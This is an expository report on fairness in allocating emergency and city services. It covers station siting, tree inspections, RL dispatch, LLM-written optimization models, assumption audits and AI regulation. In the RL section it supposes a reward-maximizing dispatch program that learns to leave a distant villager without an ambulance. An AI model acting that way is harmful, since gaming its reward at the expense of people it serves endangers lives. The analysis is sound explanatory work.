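A later Bochum working paper, *Evaluating Emergency Medical Service Locations by Response Time Distribution*, proposes comparing the response times of all calls instead of coverage alone. One of its measures, conditional value at risk, is the average response time of the slowest calls, such as the slowest tenth. Unlike a 90th percentile, it reflects even the longest waits.

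### Tree inspections in New York City

*Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) studies how New York's Department of Parks and Recreation responds to residents' reports of dangerous branches, damaged trees and roots that break up sidewalks. In 2019 the department received 93,570 requests and carried out 51,610 inspections. It had to decide how many inspections to give each of the five boroughs and which requests to inspect first.

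For a simple case with two boroughs and one kind of request, Liu and Garg derived the extra risk-weighted waiting that equity causes:

c(√(n₁r₁) − √(n₂r₂))² / s

Here n is the number of requests in a borough, r is their average risk, s is the department's spare capacity, and c depends on how reliably the department must meet its promised times. The extra waiting caused by equity is zero if the two boroughs have the same total risk, and it grows as they become less alike or as spare capacity shrinks. Its share of all waiting doesn't depend on spare capacity, though, because a tight budget increases the extra waiting and total waiting in the same proportion.

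Suppose one borough has 400 requests and another has 100, all equally risky. The plan with the least total waiting might inspect them after 6 and 12 days respectively, for a total of 3,600 days. The equity measure in this theory equalizes each borough's total waiting, which gives waits of 5 and 20 days. Inspecting every request after 8 days would also be equal in an obvious sense. Both of these plans raise total waiting by 11 percent, to 4,000 days, but the first shortens waits in the borough with 400 requests and the second shortens them in the borough with 100.

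Liu and Garg encountered this problem with the real data. The original measure penalized boroughs with few requests, so they replaced it after several rounds of discussion with the department. For each type of request, the new measure takes the gap between the typical delays in the slowest and fastest boroughs, weights it by importance, and adds up the results. Their efficiency measure adds up importance-weighted delays across the city and counts each uninspected request as a 100-day delay.

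They then simulated the department's work, using the requests that arrived in 2019 and the number of inspections it had carried out each day. A search program tested 3,200 policies. Liu and Garg also tried the best ones on requests from 2021 and 2022, which the search had not used. The table shows losses relative to what the department did, so lower numbers are better.

| Policy | Efficiency loss, 2019 | Equity loss, 2019 | Efficiency loss, 2022 | Equity loss, 2022 |
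|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual inspections | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Most efficient | 90 | 118 | 82 | 15 |
| Balanced | 92 | 60 | 86 | 10 |
| Most equitable | 106 | 28 | 102 | 8 |

The balanced policy is better than past practice on both measures in both years. This is the study's most useful result, because the department could adopt such a policy without first settling how much efficiency it would give up for equity.

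The price of equity is defined as the efficiency lost relative to the most efficient policy. For the most equitable policy, it was about 18 percent in 2019 and 25 percent in 2022. Liu and Garg call the price small because the most equitable policy was only 6.2 percent less efficient than past practice in 2019, but past practice was itself inefficient. The balanced policy was only 2 percent less efficient than the most efficient policy in 2019, and it roughly halved that policy's equity loss. A city can therefore make service somewhat more equal with little loss of efficiency, and most of the loss comes from moving from the balanced policy to the most equitable one.

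The choice of what to equalize is also open to question. The equity measure uses delays only for requests that inspectors visited, so a report that nobody inspects adds nothing to the equity loss. Under the policy that is most equitable by this measure, Queens would get 24.5 percent of the inspections although it made 40 percent of the requests. Inspectors would visit 56 percent of its hazard reports, down from 84 percent. For damage by roots, they would visit 99 percent of the reports in the Bronx and 3 percent of those in Queens. Past practice was uneven too, with only 15 percent visited in Manhattan.

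The importance scores were also a judgment. Inspectors' risk ratings differed little between types of request, and less than the department thought they should, so Liu and Garg assigned scores of 10 to hazards and 6 to the category "other". Yet inspectors in Queens had rated the "other" cases slightly riskier on average. The department may have had good reasons, but different scores would change which requests come first.

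### Who sets the parameter

Analysts often choose a default value for α. The value 1 has the best claim, since the mathematician John Nash derived the same rule from a short list of principles for fair bargaining, and engineers use it to share network capacity and time traffic signals. Chen and Hooker object that bargaining starts from what each side would have if talks failed, so an unfair start can lead to an unfair result. A district that the city has neglected for decades would enter the bargain with very little. An analyst who uses the default is still making a value choice, which a council that sees only the result is unlikely to notice.

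Officials can instead choose from a frontier of plans. In *Identifying trade-offs in equity and efficiency*, Enayati, Mayorga and colleagues (2019) calculated ambulance plans using several measures of efficiency and equity so that policy makers could choose among them. Liu and Garg found that parks department staff could best judge an objective by looking at the budgets and delays it produced, which is a good reason to show officials results instead of formulas. The objection is that officials can then see who gains from each option. The department and the researchers had a sound reason to drop a measure that penalized small boroughs, but another agency could use the same process to drop any measure that displeased a powerful borough. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest fixing α as a long-term policy, before anyone knows whom a decision will favor. That would limit such pressure, but it would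 also make a bad choice last longer.

Researchers can also ask the people affected. Lee and colleagues did this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to organizations that can use it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible destinations that differed in distance, poverty and other factors. The researchers used these choices to model each person's priorities, and treated each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go. Koenecke and colleagues (2023) surveyed Americans about online advertising for a food aid program, where reaching Spanish speakers was more expensive, and found broad support for accepting fewer enrollments overall in return for a more even distribution.

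Asking residents includes people who are left out when only officials see the frontier. But someone still has to decide whose votes count and how much. If 900 people in a town and 100 in a village vote on where to keep an ambulance, the town can win every time. Chen and Hooker describe the philosopher John Rawls's answer: choose rules as if nobody knew who they would turn out to be. A survey can imitate this by asking about invented districts, although people may answer generously when they have nothing at stake.

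Elected officials are probably the best people to make the final choice, because voters can remove them. Surveys would be most useful earlier, to test whether the equity measure describes anything residents would consider fair.

### Dispatch and relocation by reinforcement learning

In all these methods, someone writes an objective and a program solves it. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries many decisions in a simulation and gradually favors those that earn a higher reward. For ambulance relocation, the program receives each vehicle's position and whether it is busy, decides where to send a crew that has just finished a call, and gets a reward that depends on what happens next. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) cites at least four earlier systems that use reinforcement learning to dispatch or redeploy emergency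 vehicles.

The reward is often coverage or average response time, so the program inherits the value choices of the older models. Those choices may also lead to behavior that no planner intended. Suppose only one ambulance is free when a call comes from a village 20 minutes away, and there is a 60 percent chance that someone in the town, five minutes away, will call before the ambulance could return. If the program earns 1 for each call it reaches within eight minutes and 0 for any other, answering the village earns nothing, while waiting earns 0.6 on average. A program that learns well will leave the villager without an ambulance unless the designers forbid it.

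A reward described as equitable can still leave some places much farther from help than others. *OPTIC-ER* (2025), a system for underserved African communities, aims at both speed and equity. Its reward is highest when it selects the best available facility and falls with every minute of extra delay, wherever the incident is. This prevents the program from neglecting a place because it is poor or remote, and it treats places equally in the sense that each gets the best of the existing service. But the program earns the full reward for sending the nearest unit whether that unit is four minutes away or 40. Because it treats each dispatch as a separate decision, the reward does not encourage it to keep a unit in reserve for a badly served area.

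Designers can put a stronger kind of equity into the reward. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes keeping a separate total for each group and combining them with a function that gives the most weight to the worst off. Designers then have to choose the weights and define the groups, as with alpha-fairness.

### Language models that write the objective

Language models can now turn a planner's plain-language request into an optimization model and the code to solve it, which could help a small town that has no analysts. But a request such as "put our ambulances where they will do the most good" could mean the lowest average response time, the highest coverage or the most survivors.

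In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a request complete only if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same mathematical structure. They built a test from fully specified planning problems by hiding about half of the eligible facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions. The test has 100 cases and 178 hidden facts, 75 of which could change the problem itself. The language model being tested can question a simulated user, who answers only what it asks.

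Ge and colleagues found that strong models often treated a request as ready while important facts were missing, or filled the gaps with defaults without mentioning it. In one of their examples, a model assumes that a courier must return to the starting point. A model that assumed a planner wanted the lowest average response time would make the same kind of mistake, with more serious results. Their method keeps a list of unresolved gaps and uses it to decide what to ask. It recovered far more complete sets of hidden facts than the alternatives when the questions offered a choice of answers, but was only competitive with the best of them when the questions were open-ended. Offering a planner named objectives to choose from is surely better than a silent default, though the planner may never think of an objective that is missing from the list.

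Language models also make mistakes when the request is complete. *ORThought* (2025) found that language models made the most errors in constraints, followed by variables and objectives. *NLData2Opt* (2026) reports that many of the optimization models they write run but contain errors of meaning that lead to wrong solutions.

Checking the answer does not catch every error in a model. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 6,292 optimization models that language models had written. For some language models, up to 31.1 percent of the results that matched the correct optimal value still had a structural error, such as a missing constraint. In the example of the three garages, if the town wants the most calls reached within eight minutes and nobody waiting more than 14, the right answer is garage B, but a model that leaves out the 14-minute limit also selects B. If roadworks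 near the village later add two minutes to the trip, the correct model switches to garage C, while the faulty one stays with B and leaves the village waiting 16 minutes.

Errors like these should become rarer as language models improve. Disagreement over the objective is a different problem, because the tests assume that a correct answer exists. In Ge and colleagues' test, the simulated user has the hidden facts. *SAILOR* (2026), a system that questions users about missing numbers, similarly assumes that each number has a true hidden value, including the penalty weights that set how much one aim counts against another. That assumption is reasonable for the cost of an ambulance. But if the missing number is the weight of a village against a town, a good question will reveal the view of the official who answers it, which the villagers may not share.

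A more capable optimizer can still reduce the dispute. Enayati and colleagues got better results, particularly on equity, by choosing ambulance locations and dispatch rules together instead of always sending the closest vehicle. Liu and Garg's search found policies that beat past practice on both efficiency and equity. If a better program finds a plan that improves service in every district, there may be little left to dispute. But once a plan is on the frontier, any further gain for one district requires a loss for another. Each row of the alpha-fairness table is already the exact optimum for its value of α, so a perfect optimizer would return the same five rows. Even if it correctly predicted which row most residents would choose, residents of the sparse district could accept that prediction and still object to the choice.

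## Auditing and contesting allocation systems

Residents of the sparse district can object to the city's choice only if someone shows them the alternatives. An assumption audit does this by identifying the choices built into a model and testing how the allocation changes when they change. A technical audit checks that software does what its designers intended, and software that recommended garage A, B or C would pass.

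### An assumption audit step by step

Suppose an ambulance service has four stations and must close one. Old Town has 1,200 calls a year and an average response time of 3 minutes. The figures are 800 calls and 4 minutes for Riverside, 300 calls and 5.5 minutes for Hillside, and 200 calls and 6 minutes for Newfields. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a closure affects only the station's own district and that crews are always free.

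The auditor begins by listing the choices in the model: the objective, the proxy measures, the weights, the time limits, the boundaries, which calls count, the baseline, and what the model leaves out. The list should also say who made each choice and what alternative a reasonable person might prefer. The auditor should publish the list before rerunning the model, because an auditor who has already seen the results can pick the reruns that support a favored plan.

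The auditor then reruns the model with the alternatives and records who waits longer under each. The last column is based on the Ontario survival curve and the assumption that 1 percent of calls are cardiac arrests.

| Station closed | Who waits longer | Average for all calls (min) | Longest wait (min) | Reached within 4 min | Reached within 6 min | Extra cardiac deaths in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
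| None | Nobody | 3.86 | 6 | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| Old Town | 1,200 callers, by 1.5 min | 4.58 | 6 | 32% | 100% | 6.3 |
| Riverside | 800 callers, by 2.5 min | 4.66 | 6.5 | 48% | 68% | 5.3 |
| Hillside | 300 callers, by 3.5 min | 4.28 | 9 | 80% | 88% | 1.8 |
| Newfields | 200 callers, by 5 min | 4.26 | 11 | 80% | 92% | 1.4 |

A planner who wants the lowest average wait or the fewest deaths closes Newfields. A planner who wants to keep the longest wait as short as possible closes Old Town, as does one who wants the most coverage within six minutes. If the target is four minutes, the planner closes Hillside or Newfields instead.

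As with New York's hazard classes, the way areas are grouped can also change which station closes. Suppose the service closes the station whose response time is furthest below its group's average. If Old Town is grouped with Riverside, Old Town's station closes. If Riverside is instead grouped with Hillside and Newfields, Riverside's station closes, even though closing it raises the citywide average response time more than closing any other station would.

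Each station closes under at least one setting, so the service could not honestly say that the data determined the choice of Newfields. The auditor should also break down the second column by income, race and age where data are available, because 200 callers in Newfields might mostly live in one nursing home.

The next step is to test the proxy against outcomes, for example by checking whether people or places with the same score fare equally well. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues did this for software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs as a proxy for need. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients, because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically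 selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When the researchers worked with the vendor on a measure that combined cost and health, the disparity fell by 84 percent.

An auditor could apply the same test to fire protection by comparing districts with equal response times. If a four-minute response leads to far more injuries in wooden houses than in brick ones, the district with wooden houses needs more than an equal response time.

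To check for feedback, the auditor asks which data would have been different under another allocation. Even ambulance calls can change. If one in ten callers in Newfields drives to hospital after the closure, the service will record 180 calls a year there instead of 200. An auditor can compare records from before and after earlier changes, or use a source that the service does not produce, as Lum and Isaac did with a health survey in Oakland. A police department could also choose a small share of patrol locations at random to produce some records that past predictions had not shaped.

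Finally, the auditor compares every plan with doing nothing, which is the first row of the table. If a station costs $2 million a year, closing Newfields saves $2,000 per minute of added waiting, and closing Riverside saves $1,000. The council can compare those figures with other cuts, including ones outside the ambulance service. For a prediction program, doing nothing means letting officers choose where to go. If the program does no better than the officers, it is not worth its license fee.

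### Two public audits

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine Dutch government algorithms against a framework it had already published, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. The police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crime is likely so that the police can plan patrols, was among the six that did not. Publishing the framework in advance was good practice, and any agency can use it to check itself. But it mostly tests whether an organization controls its algorithm, so a department could pass with well-documented software that maximizes the wrong thing.

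The national kidney transplant network in the United States gives priority partly by waiting time, which can begin once a patient's estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Laboratories commonly used a formula that raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16 percent. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was therefore recorded at about 21 and could not yet start accumulating waiting time. The network banned such formulas in 2022. From January 2023, it required every transplant hospital to check its whole waiting list and restore the time that Black patients had lost. By March 2024, more than 14,000 of them had gained an average of about two years.

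The remedy was as important as the finding. The hospitals had to find the affected patients, most of whom could not have known that a multiplier in a laboratory formula had delayed them. The number of kidneys did not increase, so other patients moved down the list, and the network needed a reason it could defend to both groups. Its reason was that the multiplier failed the network's own standard, which was to measure kidney function. An audit of the four ambulance stations would be less conclusive, because each closure is correct by somebody's standard.

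### Emergency dispatch under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses of AI as high-risk and imposes extra duties on the companies that sell systems for these uses and the bodies that use them. High-risk uses include classifying emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, and setting priorities among them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that ranks calls to 112, Europe's emergency number, by urgency as high-risk. They also include an assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening condition, even though a human call-taker makes the decision, but exclude software that only transcribes the call.

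The line between high-risk and exempt systems is much less clear for planning tools. In one example, software that predicts how a wildfire will spread and gives a "clear recommendation of staff allocation" is high-risk, although it only supports human staff. In another, software interprets weather data to help commanders decide where to place firefighters before a likely fire. The European Commission exempts this software because it does preparatory work and a commander will confirm the result. The two tools could be nearly identical, and a vendor could probably get the exemption by presenting its recommendations as information.

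The exemption also relies too much on the commander. A person who confirms a list of positions can catch an obvious mistake but does not see the list that another objective would have produced. New York's fire officials approved every closure that the models helped them choose.

Models for choosing station locations, including most of those from RAND and the ambulance researchers, probably fall outside the rule because they determine where vehicles start, while the rule is about dispatching them. Some would also not count as AI, although the Act does not exclude optimization as such. Its new list of technologies includes systems "based on search and optimisation".

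The vendor of a high-risk system must keep a technical file. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file must include the main design choices and assumptions, the relevance of the different parameters and, most usefully, "what the system is designed to optimise for". Few rules anywhere require vendors to state the objective so directly. However, the vendor must explain only the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's technical requirements, such as accuracy, and not those between town and village. And if it sells software with a trade-off parameter, it must explain the parameter in the file but need not record the value each city chose.

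The public does not see the file either. It is meant to inform national authorities and the bodies that certify products, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026. Equality bodies and others that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documents through the national authorities when their work requires it. Residents who suspect that a dispatch system neglects their area would therefore do best to persuade an equality body to request the documents.

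Two other duties make information public. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires public authorities to register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database. The entries for a dispatch system include its intended purpose, a concise description of its inputs and operating logic, and a summary of the impact assessment. A careful vendor might mention the objective under "operating logic", but a vendor could also write just that the system "supports efficient dispatch".

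The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the public body to complete the impact assessment before using the system. The assessment covers how the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. It comes closest to an assumption audit because it covers groups as well as individuals. But the body does not have to run the system with another objective, so an ambulance service could complete the assessment without finding that Newfields would lose its station under one setting and keep it under another. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, which is explanatory text, suggests involving representatives of affected groups, which is sensible but not compulsory.

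The Omnibus lightened these duties. Public bodies can now reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and an EU office will supply a questionnaire. A vendor that claims an exemption must still register its system and keep a record of its reasoning for the authorities, but it no longer has to publish a short summary of that reasoning. The summary was the easiest way for an outsider to notice a recommendation tool disguised as intelligence.

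### The gap for crime maps

The AI Act prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Police may use software to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, but such software is generally high-risk. The police uses on the high-risk list concern individuals, so the list does not include crime maps. The European Commission gives predictions of burglary risk in a neighborhood as an example of what falls outside the list, along with systems that assign "criminality scores" to neighborhoods, provided that they do not profile anyone.

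The reason for distinguishing profiles of people from maps of places is that a profile can make someone a suspect, with consequences that a map does not have for any one person. But people inside a flagged area can still be stopped more often, and they have no profile to correct. Under the draft guidelines, a police force would have to assess and register software that ranks its emergency calls, but not software used to choose which streets it patrols.

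A lawyer could try to argue that the dispatch rule covers crime maps. Under the guidelines, the rule covers a forecasting system, even without a call, if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to dispatch first responders, who include police. But the guidelines describe emergency services as giving immediate help where there is a direct risk. Routine patrols of a street with frequent car thefts hardly fit that description, though stationing officers where a program predicts the next shooting might.

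Even if a crime map did count as high-risk police software, the public would learn little about it from the database, which keeps entries for high-risk police systems in a closed section. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the items that these entries leave out, including the description of inputs and operating logic.

### When the European rules apply

The prohibition on predicting individual offending has applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk dispatch systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

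A system already in use by that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An ambulance service that starts using dispatch software in November 2027 can therefore run it for 32 months without an impact assessment. The exemption could also discourage improvement, because replacing an unfair objective in 2028 might count as a significant change and bring the full duties forward.

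### Registers in Britain and the United States

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools for a public register. In 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments and for national bodies that deal directly with the public. Police forces and local fire services can choose whether to publish records. One of the few police entries, from Hampshire and Thames Valley, describes a tool that assesses individual risk in domestic abuse cases and does not allocate patrols.

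The form is better than most. It covers the model's task, data and performance, why the body uses the tool, what alternatives it considered, how staff use the results and how people can appeal. No question specifically covers what the tool maximizes or who would gain if it maximized something else, and a body could answer the question about alternatives by naming only other software.

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to test the "high-impact" AI they use, assess its effects and offer people a way to appeal. It does not cover cities' patrol or dispatch software, but some cities have their own rules. A 2022 New York City law requires agencies, including the police and fire departments, to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. Oakland requires its police to publish an impact report and get the city council's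 approval before they buy surveillance technology.

| Rule | Emergency dispatch software | Crime maps | What the public learns about the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file | Covered | Not covered | Nothing, because only authorities see it |
| EU database | Covered | Not covered | The purpose, and the objective if the vendor mentions it |
| UK transparency record | Voluntary for local services | Voluntary for police forces | The purpose and reasons, and the objective if the body mentions it |
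| US federal memorandum | Federal agencies only | Federal agencies only | No specific requirement |
| New York City reports | Covered | Covered | The purpose, the kinds of data and how the agency uses the results |

It is easy to confuse a system's purpose with its objective. "To help ambulances reach patients quickly" truthfully describes every row in the table of four stations, so it doesn't show which objective a system uses. A register could fix this by adding two questions: what quantity does the system maximize or minimize, and what values did you choose for its parameters?

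### Why individual appeals fit badly

When the station closes, a resident of Newfields has no individual decision to appeal, unlike someone who gets a letter refusing them a benefit. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. A caller whom the software placed in a low-priority category might use this right, but the explanation would cover why the call was in that category, not why everyone in the category waits two hours.

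Proving harm is even harder. In Newfields, the closure lengthens the wait from 6 minutes to 11, and the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by more than two thirds, from 9.5 to 2.8 percent on the Ontario curve. Yet only about one in fourteen of the patients who die after an 11-minute wait would have lived with a 6-minute one. A family that sued would have to show that their relative was among them, and on these figures the service could always answer that the patient would probably have died anyway.

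Even the district as a whole could not prove from local records that it was worse off without the station. With 20 cardiac arrests in ten years, it would expect about two survivors with the station and one without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence has to combine the allocation itself with studies of many thousands of patients elsewhere. This is a good reason to let people challenge an allocation before it takes effect, using predicted waits instead of recorded deaths.

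A successful individual appeal can also leave others worse off. If a persistent caller persuades the service to prioritize one address, neighbors who did not complain wait longer for help.

### Remedies for groups

A city should at least give residents notice before a change. New York gave 45 days' notice in 2003, but residents had only one list of closures to discuss. A notice is much more useful if it includes a table like the one for the four stations.

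Opponents who have access to the model can produce their own table of results, and the computing now costs next to nothing. With the call records, a residents' group could have a language model write the code to rerun the analysis under another objective, although someone would need to check the code for missing constraints. Releasing the records raises a privacy problem, because a single overdose call from a hamlet can identify a patient. Grouping calls by square kilometre and by month would remove most of that risk without greatly affecting a siting model.

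A city can also publish several plans itself, which helps people who have no analyst. Officials could, however, put two absurd plans beside the one they want. Requiring every published plan to be the best one under a named objective would prevent this. The rule would exclude closing Riverside, which is not the best choice in any column, and limit the debate to plans that someone could seriously defend.

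Group complaints allow people to challenge a pattern without finding an individual victim. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organization can complain to the national authority about a breach of the Act. This covers a service that skipped its impact assessment, but choosing an objective that favors the town is not a breach. England and Wales have a broader procedure for policing. Since 2018, designated organizations have been able to bring a "super-complaint" about any feature of policing that appears to be significantly harming the public. Inspectors investigate and can make recommendations, but they cannot order a force to move its officers. The court that heard the Chicago residents' case could have gone further, but the residents settled in exchange for published response times.

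Expiry dates help with choices that nobody would otherwise revisit. A council could approve a trade-off parameter or a set of hazard regions for five years, after which the department would have to justify it again with new data. An expiry date would have been useful in New York, where temporary budget cuts became the baseline for later cuts. Expiry dates suit model inputs better than firehouses, because a firehouse lasts for decades and its crews and neighbors need to know that it will stay.

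Publishing alternative plans probably achieves the most for the least money. It informs everyone at once and does not depend on a lawsuit. It also makes the other remedies work better, since people who file a complaint or attend a hearing need a rival plan to compare with the current one.

### Cost, delay, security and capture

Audits cost money that could pay for crews. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites an official estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That is a few percent of the cost of one fire company, given that New York expected to save about $8 million by closing six in 2003. It is a large sum for a rural service with three ambulances, which would need a shared audit or a simple template. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that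 the Omnibus only delayed them. The criticism is partly justified here, because a service could spend the whole sum on documentation and never rerun its model, even though the reruns cost less.

Delay is a fair objection when a city is short of money. If the $8 million was a yearly figure, each 45-day notice period for the six closures cost New York about $1 million. That cost seems acceptable for a decision that may last for decades. Delay would not be acceptable during an emergency, so residents should be able to challenge dispatch rules but not stop an individual dispatch.

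Security is a concern mainly for the police, because medical emergencies don't depend on where ambulances are. A burglar could use tonight's patrol map, but would learn almost nothing useful from the model's objective, the list of crimes it counts or last year's patrol hours by district. Police can therefore keep current deployments secret and publish the rest, a distinction the EU's closed register does not make.

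Capture by organized residents is the most difficult problem. Suppose Old Town has a residents' association with two lawyers among its members, and Newfields has no one to represent it. Most of the speakers at an open hearing will come from Old Town, and the service may close the Newfields station for that reason alone. Requiring objectors to say which plan they prefer helps, because an association that wants to keep its own station then has to name the district that should lose one. The city could also pay an independent analyst to argue for any district that sends no one. Neither measure removes the advantage of being organized, but a closed process doesn't remove it either. Organized residents can still lobby the mayor privately, and the residents of Newfields don't learn that there was another plan.
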